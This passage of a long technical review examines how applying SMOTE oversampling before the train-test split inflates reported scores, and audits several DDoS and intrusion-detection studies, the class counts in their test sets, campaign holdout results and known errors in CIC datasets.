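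Roy repeated the comparison on two more datasets. Among 3,150 customers of an Iranian telephone company, the wrong order raised F1 by 12.7 points with SMOTE and 0.05 with class weighting. The 12.7 is probably an average over both remedies, like the 13.1 for Telco, because he presents the two figures together. Among 10,000 bank customers, F1 rose by 30.5 points with SMOTE and 0.02 with class weighting. The sizes of these increases are hard to compare across datasets, but in all three the wrong order raised F1 much more with SMOTE than with class weighting.

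In his audit, Roy did not reproduce the best-known published result on the Telco data, an accuracy of 99.01% from a support vector machine trained after SMOTE-ENN, and he doesn't claim to know what produced it. His faulty runs with plain SMOTE averaged only 84%. If the study's researchers ran SMOTE-ENN on the whole table, the deletion of hard cases from the test set could account for some of the 15-point difference.

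### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The measured inflation in AUC ranges from almost nothing to half the scale. Part of the variation comes from how many rows the researcher adds. In both simulations and real data, Blagus and Lusa found more bias when SMOTE created more rows. The bias should therefore also grow with the imbalance, as Demircioğlu found. His rule of thumb is that each step in the ratio of majority to minority rows (from 1:1 to 2:1, say) adds about 0.10 to the AUC, until the score gets near the maximum of 1.0. He applied the rule to a paper that claimed to detect bone metastases invisible to radiologists with an AUC of 0.85. The paper's data had a ratio of 2.3, and he estimates that the true AUC could be 0.65 to 0.70.

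The rule is only a rough guide because it comes from simulated data and from small datasets with imbalance ratios of at most 4. Roy writes that his effect also scales with the imbalance, but his figures don't support this. Among his three datasets, the largest rise is in the bank data, which has a ratio of 3.9, even though the Iranian data has the highest ratio, at 5.4.

Card fraud data is much more imbalanced. Kabane (2024), in *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, used 284,807 card transactions, of which about 490 (0.172%) were fraudulent, so full balancing needs nearly 580 synthetic rows for each real fraud. Kabane reports significantly lower scores for XGBoost, a method that builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, when resampling came after the split. The direction agrees with the other studies, but the size of the gap deserves less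 weight. Kabane writes that the study resampled only after the split, which suggests that at least some of the before-split scores come from other people's papers, where the settings and data preparation could also differ.

Studies disagree on whether the error inflates scores less when there are more minority rows. When Blagus and Lusa made five SMOTE rows per minority row in data without signal, the AUC was too high by 0.29 with 100 rows in total and by less in larger datasets. On real data, they found a bias of 0.23 for a small lung dataset and a marginal bias for two very large ones. In Demircioğlu's simulation, also on data without signal, the bias was largely independent of sample size. Vandewiele and colleagues reached their AUC of 0.95 on random data with 1,000 minority rows. The choice of model may explain the disagreement, since Blagus and Lusa used only single decision trees. CIC-IDS2017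 has more than 128,000 DDoS flows, but that number alone doesn't show that its scores are safe from the error.

The number of rows probably matters more when the classes differ. A leaked row helps a model only on test rows it would otherwise get wrong. If attacks look different from benign traffic and there are thousands of examples, a new attack flow already has many genuine attack flows near it, so a synthetic neighbour adds little. If the data are pure noise, genuine neighbours don't help the model, however many there are.

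### Why little room is left at 99%

The easier the classes are to separate, the less leakage can raise the score, because neither AUC nor accuracy can exceed 1. A model with a correct score of 0.60 can gain up to 0.40 from leakage, but one with a correct score of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01. On a breast cancer dataset that was easy to classify, Blagus and Lusa found that oversampling before the split and oversampling after it gave almost the same result.

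For each case above, the next table shows the share of the gap to a perfect AUC that the error closed. The Telco value is again based on the assumption that only the SMOTE runs were inflated.

| Data | AUC, correct order | AUC, wrong order | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (Vandewiele and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Return of breast tumours (Blagus and Lusa) | 0.54 | 0.91 | 80% |
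| Preterm birth, support vector machine with SMOTE (Vandewiele and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.97 | 91% |
| Telco churn, average (Roy) | 0.80 | about 0.91 | about 55% |

If the error closed a similar share of the gap to a perfect score on a dataset with a correct AUC of 0.99, the reported AUC would be between 0.995 and 0.999, a rise of less than 0.01. A DDoS paper can therefore contain the error and still report nearly the correct score. For the same reason, a score of 99.9% doesn't prove leakage, although leakage produces scores like that.

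Inflating accuracy by less than a percentage point can still matter. Published DDoS detectors often differ by less than that, so a small leak can decide which one looks best. A small increase can also greatly reduce the apparent number of errors. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy, for example, halves it.

The other reason is that a detector can reach 99% accuracy while doing poorly on the rare class, so the error can still raise that class's score a lot. The invented detector from the beginning recognised 99.8% of attacks but only 60% of benign flows, and its accuracy was still 99.4%. Suppose a researcher balances the data before the split and the detector gets 99% of the mostly synthetic benign test rows right. With equal classes, its accuracy is the average of 99.8% and 99%, which is also 99.4%, but its recall for benign traffic has risen from 60% to 99%. The ceiling argument therefore applies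 only when the correct score for the rare class is also near 99%.

### How often researchers make the error

The broadest estimate comes from Intharah and colleagues' survey of 25 years of SMOTE. Their literature search returned 22,426 distinct records, of which 14,738 applied an existing resampling method to a practical problem. They drew 300 of these at random, 100 from each of three periods, and tried to get the full text of the first 50 in each period. They obtained 116 of those 150 papers, and 110 of the 116 were in fact applications.

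| Period | Records in the search | Papers read in full | Resampled before the split | Resampled training data only | Did not say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 1,198 | 29 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 2,543 | 42 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| Since 2024 | 10,997 | 39 | 13 | 21 | 5 |
| All | 14,738 | 110 | 46 | 41 | 23 |

The unweighted share is 46 of 110 papers, or 42%. But three quarters of the applications date from 2024 or later, while only about a third of the sampled papers do. Intharah and colleagues therefore weighted each period by its number of records, which gives 0.081 × 11/29 + 0.173 × 22/42 + 0.746 × 13/39 = 37%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 25.6% to 48.4%, mainly because the 39 most recent papers receive most of the weight.

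The 37% assumes that none of the papers that don't report the order made the error. With the same weights, these papers are about 16% of the total, so the true share could be as high as 53% if all of them resampled before splitting. The share with the error shows no clear trend over the three periods, although more than half of the papers since 2024 state that they resampled only the training data, up from about a third or fewer in earlier periods.

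Sessions of Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, coded each paper under written rules, and separate sessions coded every paper again without seeing the first result. The two codings agreed 96.4% of the time on the questions about safeguards in the full texts, including this one. Another session settled the differences, with the two answers in random order. The human researchers checked 86 of the settled codes, including every change that could affect a count, and found no mistakes. Two sessions of the same model could still agree because they misread a paper in the same way. The human check only partly covers this, through a random sample of the codes on which both sessions had agreed.

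The count includes papers that didn't state the error outright but reported row numbers that could only have come from resampling the whole dataset. By the same standard, 46 papers calculated their results on resampled test data, so their scores don't describe performance on the natural class mix. Accuracy was the most common score, reported in 92 of the 110 papers, while only 48 reported an ROC AUC.

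Counts within single fields vary widely. In the preterm-birth literature, 11 of 24 studies made the error. Demircioğlu found that five of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 (15%) described their methods in a way that strongly suggested the error, and one more was too vague to judge. He concludes that the error isn't widespread in radiomics. However, his search terms included "undersampling" and "imbalance", so some of the 34 papers may not have used oversampling.

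Researchers who study resampling itself seem to be more careful. Among 71 experimental studies of resampling, Intharah and colleagues found only one whose numbers showed that the whole dataset had been oversampled before the split. Another 34 stated that they had resampled only the training data. The remaining 36 didn't say, so more than one study may have made the error. Still, the contrast with the applied papers suggests that the error is most common where SMOTE is a routine step rather than the subject of the research.

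Much DDoS research uses SMOTE in just that way, but the 37% comes from a survey of every field and is not an estimate for DDoS detection. Medicine is the largest field, with 106 of the 289 confirmed applications in the full random sample, while security of all kinds accounts for 22. At that rate, only about eight of the 110 papers read in full would concern security, and fewer would concern DDoS attacks. The search also found only papers that mention both oversampling and imbalance in the title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed a DDoS paper that mentions SMOTE only in its methods section.

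## Checking a DDoS study for oversampling before the split

A reader who suspects that a DDoS study oversampled before the split usually has only the paper, and sometimes its code, to check. The reported counts and scores may not be consistent with the steps the paper describes.

### Descriptions, flowcharts and code

The best descriptions identify the rows that went into SMOTE. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, splits its events 64/16/20 into training, validation and test sets. It reports applying SMOTE-NC, a version of SMOTE for tables that mix numbers and categories, only to the training set. The authors also checked that the test set contains 19.9% to 20.0% of each class. Actual counts would have been better evidence, because a stratified split of oversampled data would also put 20% of each class in the test set.

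The order in which a paper lists its steps is weaker evidence. *Intrusion Detection Using Machine Learning*, which uses a version of UNSW-NB15, lists standardisation, imbalance handling, dimensionality reduction and then the train-test split. The authors may have run the steps in that order, or they may just have found it convenient to present them that way, so the list is only a reason to look closer.

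Flowcharts have the same weakness because they often simplify. In *Advancing DDoS Attack Detection*, Alfatemi, Rahouti and colleagues (2024) describe their diagram as running from data preparation through SMOTE to a neural network. The description doesn't mention a split, although they certainly made one.

Code is better evidence, if it has been released. In Python, SMOTE is usually run with `fit_resample` and the split with `train_test_split`. A script makes the error if it calls `fit_resample` on the full table and then passes the result to `train_test_split`. Variable names can mislead, though. *Exploratory Analysis of Cyberattack Patterns on E-Commerce Platforms Using Statistical Methods* (2025) sets aside a test set, applies SMOTE to the remaining rows, and then splits the oversampled rows again into X_train and X_test. Any score on that X_test comes from oversampled data, even though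 the real test set was not oversampled. A reader therefore has to trace the rows back to the original file. The published results may also have come from an earlier version of the script, so a rerun that reproduces the published score is more convincing than the code alone.

### What the size of the test set reveals

Suppose a dataset has M majority rows and m minority rows, and a share t of the data goes to the test set. If the researchers split the data at random before oversampling, the test set has about tM majority rows and tm minority rows. If they first oversampled the minority class to balance the whole dataset, the test set has about tM rows of each class. It then has more minority rows than the original dataset whenever M/m is greater than 1/t, which is 5 for a 20% test set and about 3.3 for a 30% one.

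A test set with more minority rows than the whole original dataset must contain copies or synthetic rows. For example, *Comparative Analysis of Oversampling Techniques and Feature Selection for Intrusion Detection* reports 36 infiltration flows in CIC-IDS2017 and describes a 70/30 split. The test set should have about 11 of them, and it can't have more than 36 unless someone added rows.

A smaller excess of attacks in the test set can also be a sign of oversampling before the split. If a dataset has 1,000 attacks, a random 20% test set will contain about 200, and chance will rarely change that by more than 40. A test set with 500 attacks therefore needs an explanation, though oversampling isn't the only possible one. For example, a split by time could have put a long attack in the test period.

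Even a test set with more attacks than the original data could supply doesn't prove that the researchers oversampled before splitting. They could have split the data first and then oversampled the training and test sets separately. Their scores would still be wrong, because most of the test attacks would be synthetic and the proportion of attacks would be artificial, but no training row would have been generated from a test row.

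Equal classes in the test set are weaker evidence of oversampling before the split, because undersampling can also produce them. *Enhanced Multi-Class DDoS Attack Identification using a Meta-Learning Ensemble* (Indra Kumar, Ishigaki and Kamath Belman, 2026) uses CIC-DDoS2019, where only 0.16% of flows are benign, yet its test set has 3,375 flows from each of three attack types and 3,372 benign ones. The classes are nearly equal because the study drew a sample of about 48,000 flows, divided evenly among the four classes. The full dataset has more than 100,000 benign flows, easily enough to supply the 12,000 needed. This undersampling makes the precision figures artificial but doesn't create any copies. The paper reports applying SMOTE only to the training data, where there would have been little imbalance left to correct.

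A paper's counts can also contradict a clear description of its method. Efendi, Widiasari and Christianto (2026) recorded 1,532,029 flows, about a fifth of them attacks, for *A Hybrid Imbalanced DDoS Detection Framework Utilizing CNN, LSTM, and K-Means SMOTE*. They write that they split the data 80/20 and oversampled only the training part, using a version of SMOTE that first groups the minority rows into clusters. Their test set should therefore have about 306,000 flows, but the entries in their confusion matrix add up to 1,532,029. Either they scored the model on every flow, including those it had trained on, or they scaled the test results up to the full dataset's size.

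The matrix contains exactly the original numbers of attacks and benign flows, so it isn't evidence of an oversampled test set. But elsewhere Efendi and colleagues write that they trained and tested all their models on the balanced dataset, which is inconsistent with both the matrix and their earlier description.

### The number of synthetic rows

Some authors report how many rows SMOTE created, which can show whether they oversampled before the split. If the majority class has M rows, the minority class has m, and a fraction t of the data is held out for testing, balancing the whole dataset adds M − m rows, while balancing only the training part adds about (1 − t)(M − m).

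Berbiche and El Alami (2024), in *For Robust DDoS Attack Detection by IDS*, give conflicting figures on whether they oversampled before or after the split. They combined 686,012 benign flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 1,730 flows from a UDP flood, and say they set aside 12% of the rows for testing before applying SMOTE. Balancing the remaining 88% would take about 602,000 synthetic attacks, but they report 684,282, which is exactly the number needed to balance the whole dataset (686,012 − 1,730). However, they later give the size of the minority class before oversampling as 1,517, which is about 88% of 1,730 and fits the training part. They may have calculated the 684,282 from the full class sizes instead of counting the rows that SMOTE produced.

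Their final comparison has a more serious problem, because the models may have trained on some of the flows used to test them. Berbiche and El Alami merged the balanced sets into one large training set and tested the models on a new 12% sample of the real data. The training set includes all 686,012 flows from another attack in the dataset, and they don't describe removing the ones they drew for testing. If they didn't remove them, the models had already trained on every test flow from that attack, and SMOTE would have used many of the UDP-flood flows in the test set as parents. The test set would still pass every check described so far, since all its flows are real and in their natural proportions, so the absence of synthetic rows isn't enough to rule out the error.

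### Recovering the class mix from the scores

If a paper gives no counts for the test set, its scores may still reveal the class mix. The formula for precision can be rearranged to give the prevalence p:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (FPR ÷ TPR) × precision ÷ (1 − precision)

By its own description, *LSTM SMOTE* (2024), a preprint about a neural network that reads traffic as a sequence, makes the error of oversampling before the split. It describes applying SMOTE first and making an 80/20 split afterwards, and it reports selecting every attack record in the dataset for oversampling.

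However, their scores don't fit a balanced test set. With SMOTE, they report a recall of 96.2% for attacks and 97.3% for normal traffic, so the false positive rate is 2.7%. On a balanced test set, the precision for attacks would be 97.3%. They report 93.6%, which by the formula corresponds to a test set with about 29% attacks. They may have used SMOTE to balance the data only partly, or they may have tested on real records after all.

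The scores could also simply be wrong. The reported F1 of 98.3% for attacks is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall. The correct value is 94.9%. The headline accuracy of 99.50% is also impossible if it comes from the same test data. Accuracy is the average of the two classes' recalls, weighted by class size, so it would have to be between 96.2% and 97.3%.

Readers often can't do any of these calculations. For a review of DDoS detection in software-defined networks, which a central program controls, Ganeshan and Ramasamy (2026) read 158 papers in full and excluded 35 because their authors hadn't properly specified the data, including its size and the shares of attack and benign traffic.

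### Verdicts on six studies

*Intrusion Detection in Software Defined Networks with Imbalanced Attack Classes* (Chatzimiltis, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of reporting. The study used data from a competition that supplied separate training and test sets, and the paper lists the number of flows of every type in both. After cleaning, the test set has 511,540 flows, including 23,160 from DDoS attacks and just two from the Heartbleed attack. The paper describes resampling only the training set and links to the code.

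The table gives a verdict for each of the six DDoS and intrusion-detection studies that report enough to assess.

| Study | Data | Reported score | When the authors oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LSTM SMOTE* | Own recording, 1,048,575 records | 99.50% accuracy | Before the split, according to the description; the scores don't confirm it |
| Alfatemi and colleagues | 225,745 flows from a CIC dataset | 99.98% accuracy | Not clearly stated; probably training data only |
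| Berbiche and El Alami | DDoS part of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | F1 of 0.97 (XGBoost) | Not clearly stated; the counts conflict |
| Efendi and colleagues | Own recording, 1,532,029 flows | 95.61% accuracy | Training data only, according to the description; the test counts don't fit |
| Chatzimiltis and colleagues | Competition data, 14 attack types | 99.87% accuracy (decision tree) | Training data only |
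| Indra Kumar and colleagues | Balanced sample of CIC-DDoS2019 | 96% accuracy | Training data only |

Only one of the six studies describes oversampling before the split, and its scores leave some doubt about whether this happened. The six aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common the error is in DDoS research. A high score is a poor indicator of the error, because two of the three highest accuracies come from studies that probably or certainly did not oversample their test data.

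Some researchers keep the test set clean but make the same error during validation. This happened in the e-commerce study, where the oversampled rows were split a second time. Chatzimiltis and colleagues may have done it too. Their captions indicate that they ran five-fold cross-validation on the resampled training data, although one sentence in the text refers to the original data. The accuracy of their nearest-neighbour model fell from 99.71% in cross-validation to 99.54% on the real test set, while their four tree-based models improved slightly. Related rows could have caused this pattern by helping the nearest-neighbour model most during cross-validation, but the class mix also changed between the two tests and could be the cause instead.

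*Multi-Stage Optimized Machine Learning Framework for Network Intrusion Detection* (2020) splits CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 70/30 and lists the class counts that SMOTE produced in the training sample. It then compares training accuracy with cross-validation accuracy, before and after SMOTE, and treats the small gap between them as evidence against overfitting. If the rows were oversampled before they were divided into folds, the small gap after SMOTE could mislead researchers, because it would appear whether or not the model overfitted.

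Validation scores like these don't directly inflate the final test score. But researchers use them to choose models and settings, so they can end up with a worse detector.

### The 99.98% detector

Alfatemi and colleagues trained a residual network, a deep neural network with shortcuts between its layers, and report an accuracy of 99.98%. They give conflicting descriptions of when they applied SMOTE. In the theoretical part of their paper, the first step of training is to apply SMOTE to the dataset, D. In the methods section, they split the data 80/20, rescale the columns and then apply SMOTE to the training rows (X_train and y_train).

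The methods section deserves more weight because it describes the experiment and names the variables, while the other passage only outlines the approach. In one version of that outline, the network trains first on D and then on the balanced version of D. If D were the whole dataset, the network would see every test row before SMOTE was used, and the split would be pointless. D therefore probably means the training data, but Alfatemi and colleagues give no class counts, confusion matrix or code that could confirm this.

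DDoS flows are probably a slight majority in the file Alfatemi and colleagues used, although they justify SMOTE by the scarcity of attacks. The file has 225,745 flows, labelled either benign or DDoS, and appears to be the part of CIC-IDS2017 that contains the Friday afternoon attack. The whole of CIC-IDS2017 has 128,027 DDoS flows, all from that attack. If the file contains all of them, they make up 57% of its flows, and the other 97,718 flows (43%) are benign.

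The next table shows what each order of steps would produce from these class sizes, ignoring the few rows removed for missing values.

| | SMOTE on the whole file, then split | Split, then SMOTE on the training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benign flows created | 30,309 | about 24,200 |
| Attacks in the test set | about 25,600 | about 25,600 |
| Real benign flows in the test set | about 19,500 | about 19,500 |
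| Synthetic benign flows in the test set | about 6,100 | 0 |
| Size of the test set | about 51,200 | about 45,100 |

A confusion matrix would show whether the study oversampled before the split, because the test set's size would differ by about 6,000 flows depending on the order. The published precision of 99.98% and recall of 99.96% aren't enough to tell, because they imply an accuracy of about 99.97% either way. With so few errors, the scores are also rounded too coarsely to calculate the class mix.

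Even if they did oversample first, the error would have little room to inflate accuracy on this file. Each benign flow would be a parent of 0.6 synthetic rows on average, compared with 18 for each attack in the earlier example with ten benign flows per attack. Synthetic rows would make up about 12% of the test set. If the model classified all of them correctly, its accuracy on the real test flows would still be 99.977%. That calculation leaves out any help the model got from synthetic training rows with parents in the test set, which the published figures don't let us calculate. Still, there is no good reason to call the study faulty, and its near-perfect score probably has another cause.

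### No before-and-after experiment on network flows

A study could measure the effect on DDoS scores by running the same detector on the same flows twice, changing only whether SMOTE comes before or after the split. No published study appears to have done this. *Resampling Imbalanced Network Intrusion Datasets to Identify Rare Attacks* (2023) comes closest. It compares two designs on network intrusion data, but it moves random undersampling, which doesn't leak test flows into training.

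We don't know how much oversampling before the split inflates accuracy in DDoS detection. We can't assume that the large increases measured on medical and customer data apply, because the effect depends on the class imbalance, the model and how easily the classes can be told apart. Measuring the effect on DDoS data would be easy, since the datasets are public and moving the oversampling after the split takes a few lines of code.

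Nobody seems to have counted how often DDoS researchers make this error, and the 37% estimate covers uses of SMOTE in every field. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, draws on 151 works and argues that differences in evaluation design best explain why careful studies disagree about which detection algorithm is most accurate. But Le chose the works by judgement and acknowledges that the review's statements about frequency come from one person's reading, not a tally, so the review can't show how common this error is.

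## Why DDoS scores can stay near-perfect after the resampling is corrected

A detector can score above 99% on public intrusion data without any resampling. Campos trained standard classifiers on CIC-IDS2017 in its original class mix, with almost every setting at its default. A random forest and a single decision tree both distinguished attacks from benign traffic with an F1 of 0.997 on a shuffled 70/30 split and 0.999 in stratified ten-fold cross-validation. Logistic regression scored only 0.814 on the 70/30 split, so the task isn't easy for every model.

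Oversampling contributed nothing to these scores, so moving SMOTE after the split wouldn't bring similar ones down to a realistic level.

### Flows from one attack run

The DDoS attack in CIC-IDS2017 was a single twenty-minute run that produced about 128,000 flows. A random 70/30 split puts roughly 90,000 of them in the training set and 38,000 in the test set. The model is tested on flows that the same machines sent to the same server, often within seconds of the flows it learned from.

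Oversampling only the training rows can still leave scores inflated. SMOTE then builds no synthetic rows from test flows, but it still interpolates between training flows from the same run as the test flows, so the synthetic rows still fall among the test flows. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes an evaluation that fits its data-dependent preparation steps on the training folds only. The paper still warns that random cross-validation inflates its scores, because flows from one campaign land in both training and test folds.

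Whole-campaign holdout avoids the problem by keeping all flows from one attack run out of training. The researcher tests the model on that run, then repeats the procedure for every other run. Campos did this with random forests and XGBoost, undersampling the majority class in training only. The table gives his best binary result for each dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. All three results come from shallow trees with a maximum depth of three.

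| Dataset | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected version | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best model missed more than half of the attack flows. Models that also classified the type of attack did worse. Their best F1 was 0.506, compared with 0.998 on the ordinary split.

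Campos cut the benign flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from about 13.5 million to 2 million to reduce the class imbalance. This raised the share of attacks from 17% to 58%, which also raised the measured precision. His recall and balanced accuracy imply a false positive rate of about 14%, so the same model's precision would be about 50% with the original mix.

The random forest did worse with deeper trees on this dataset. Its F1 fell from 0.767 at depth three to 0.665 at depth ten, as its recall dropped from 69% to 50%. The deeper trees may have been learning details of particular runs, though on the original CIC-IDS2017 the forest improved with depth.

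### How much of the drop is leakage

The 0.40 drop from 0.997 to 0.596 is an inexact measure of the effect of related flows, because the models changed along with the split. The models for the ordinary split used default settings and no balancing, while those for the holdout used trees of limited depth and undersampled training data. These changes probably aren't the main cause of the drop, since undersampling benign traffic usually raises recall and the holdout models failed mostly on recall.

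A bigger difficulty is that holding out a run also removes a kind of attack from the training data. The five denial-of-service runs in CIC-IDS2017 each used a different tool, such as Slowloris or GoldenEye. The two password-guessing runs attacked different services, and the DDoS, botnet and web attacks have only one run each. A model tested on a held-out run therefore usually has to detect a tool that was missing from its training data, and for DDoS the whole attack type is missing. Campos regards this as a conservative test of generalisation. This is reasonable to test, but a failure could come from the new tool, the loss of related flows, or both.

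The boundaries between campaigns are also approximate, because the public datasets don't label individual campaigns and Campos sometimes used the day of recording instead. He left DDoS out of the multiclass test on CIC-IDS2017 because the dataset has only one DDoS run.

In UNSW-NB15, by contrast, each attack type appears in all four parts that Campos treated as separate experiments, so the model always trains on other examples of the attack it is tested on. Under whole-campaign holdout, a random forest kept a balanced accuracy of 99.3% in binary detection. Balanced accuracy fell to 38.2% when the forest had to name the attack type, and many of the types are very rare. If the four parts really are separate runs, removing related flows from the training data did little harm to binary detection on this dataset.

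Results on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 support the same conclusion. Campos gives no ordinary-split score for it, but Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, reports an F1 of about 0.987 on a random split of the same release. Zaro sampled the data differently and set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that holding out whole campaigns lowers the score by about 0.04 on the corrected data. If so, much of the 0.40 drop on the original data would depend on that version's errors.

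Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, made a cleaner comparison. They used 3.6 million flows from a test bed of connected devices, where the attack traffic came in 126 capture files. They trained LightGBM, another method that builds trees in sequence, on a random split and on a split that kept each capture file whole, using the same settings and columns for both.

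| Columns used | Attack recall, whole captures | Attack recall, random split | Macro F1, whole captures | Macro F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except device addresses and timestamps | 79.7% | 93.7% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Traffic behaviour only | 89.3% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 88.7% |

The random split raised recall by 14 points in one case and 5 in the other, but macro F1 didn't rise, which Roy and Minu attribute to more false alarms. The averages come from only three random divisions of the captures, and macro F1 under whole-capture holdout varied by 6 to 8 points between divisions, so the differences in macro F1 may be due to chance. Leakage between related flows does affect results on this data, but by far less than 40 points.

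### Floods are easy to recognise

Those averages cover every kind of attack, and denial-of-service floods behave differently from the rest. In Roy and Minu's whole-capture test, the three non-linear models found at least 99.8% of denial-of-service flows from traffic behaviour alone. No model found any of the DNS beaconing, in which an infected device sends occasional disguised queries to its controller.

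Zaro also removed entire attack families from training. The table shows the share of flows from the excluded family that each model detected at a threshold set for 1% false positives. The convolutional network is a small neural network that scans the columns of a flow.

| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
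| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% |

The models detected every DDoS flow in the test without having trained on any, so near-perfect DDoS detection on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 doesn't depend on having related DDoS flows in training. Zaro attributes the result to denial-of-service flows, which stayed in training and have similar volume statistics. On a corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest again detected all the unseen DDoS flows and XGBoost detected 94.3%, but the convolutional network detected only 40.6%.

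Zaro also trained on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested on the latest 30%. The tree models' detection of known attacks barely fell, from 100% to 99.5% and 99.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first and last parts of the DDoS traffic come from the same twenty-minute run.

CIC-DDoS2019 seems to be just as easy. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) split the dataset into contiguous blocks with gaps between them, to keep neighbouring flows on the same side of the split. They undersampled the data instead of adding synthetic rows. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on validation data, a decision tree that applies at most five tests to each flow missed 0.17% of attacks. Combining it with a small neural network cut that to 0.08%.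 On a held-out day of mostly unfamiliar attack types, the neural network didn't help, and the tree alone determined the decision.

DDoS scores can stay near-perfect partly because the attacks are so uniform. According to *A Flow is a Stream of Packets*, eight of the eleven attack types in CIC-DDoS2019 have a median of two packets per flow, while benign flows have a median of four and an average of about thirteen. The detector in that study was more than 99.9% accurate using only the first two packets of a flow.

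Campos's results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 seem to contradict the claim that DDoS scores can stay near-perfect. His multiclass XGBoost model correctly labeled only 0.2% of DDoS flows. A second model, trained to separate DDoS from all other traffic, raised recall to 68.4%, but its precision was 50.3%, so about half of its alarms were false. By his flow counts, it wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the non-DDoS traffic.

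Both models had a harder task than a detector that only separates attacks from normal traffic. The multiclass model is wrong if it labels a DDoS flow as ordinary denial of service, even though that label would still raise an alarm. The dedicated model learns that ordinary denial-of-service flows are not DDoS, and those flows probably helped Zaro's models. Zaro also used corrected data. The low recall therefore shows that the models couldn't reliably tell DDoS from other traffic, including other attacks, but it doesn't show that they mistook DDoS flows for normal traffic.

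### Duplicate rows

Some public datasets contain exact duplicate rows before anyone resamples them. A random split then has the same effect as copying minority rows before the split.

The share of duplicate records varies widely among the newer datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. In *A Structural Analysis of Intrusion Detection System Datasets and Practical Implications*, da Silva, de Souza Silva and colleagues (2026) compared complete rows and found that 53.34% of the 45 million records in CIC IoT 2023, which includes DDoS attacks, were duplicates. Two datasets from 2024 had about 50%, a third dataset had 3.23%, and CIC IIoT 2025 had none. Alemayehu and colleagues found so many duplicates in Edge-IIoTset, another dataset used in DDoS research, that they limited the conclusions they drew from it.

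Repeated rows aren't always a mistake. *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) points out that repeats within the training data can reflect how common a behaviour is. The harm comes from rows that appear in both the training and test data.

Exact duplicates don't matter for DDoS detection on the corrected CIC-IDS2017. Campos counts 95,144 DDoS flows in that release, and Zaro has the same number after removing 384,746 exact copies, about 18% of the rows. Comparing their other counts shows that the copies were all benign traffic, port scans or infiltration. The DDoS flows resemble one another, but no two are identical in every column.

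### Errors in the CIC datasets

A TCP connection closes only after both sides have sent a FIN packet to signal that they have finished. But CICFlowMeter, the tool that turned the recorded packets into flows, ended each flow at the first FIN. The few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label, often just two packets long. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that these leftover flows made up 25.9% of CIC-IDS2017.

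The labels were also based only on machines and times, so a failed connection from an attacking machine counted as an attack even if it carried no data. One attack tool, DoS Hulk, was outdated and sent the server requests to close connections that the tool was meant to hold open.

Engelen and colleagues repaired the tool, rebuilt the flows from the original packets and relabelled the empty connections, which together changed more than 20% of the traffic records. They then trained a random forest on a 75/25 split of the original and corrected versions.

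| Attack type | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average of all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dataset lost a quarter of its DDoS flows, but the DDoS score hardly changed. So the errors weren't the source of the near-perfect score, at least on this kind of split. The scores for the rare attacks changed a lot, but this barely showed in the weighted average because those classes are small.

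The errors can lower scores more when a whole campaign is held out. The leftover flows have features that depend on the attack tool, and Engelen and colleagues found that the forest had memorised these features. This works on a random split because leftover flows from the same tool are in both the training and test sets. Under holdout, the memorised features no longer match the test flows. This could explain why correcting the data raised Campos's holdout score from 0.596 to 0.949, while ordinary splits gave about 0.99 with or without the errors.

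Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the work to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. They reported many further errors in how the attacks were run, how the tool computed the columns, and how the flows were documented and labelled. They also released the rebuilt data that Campos and Zaro later used. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists another repaired version, LYCOS-IDS2017, produced with a rewritten tool. However, *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) notes that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks the standard limit on how long an active flow may last, so its flows still differ from those a real network would record.

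### Features that identify the test bed

Attacks in a staged dataset are easy to recognise from how they were staged. In Roy and Minu's data, one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one attack category, and each type of attack had its own recording period. Adding timestamps to the behaviour columns raised LightGBM's macro F1 from 92.6% to 99.3%, even though the test captures were new to the model. Recall for one attack, in which a machine secretly relays other devices' traffic, rose from 35.7% to 99.5% because the model had learned when the attack took place.

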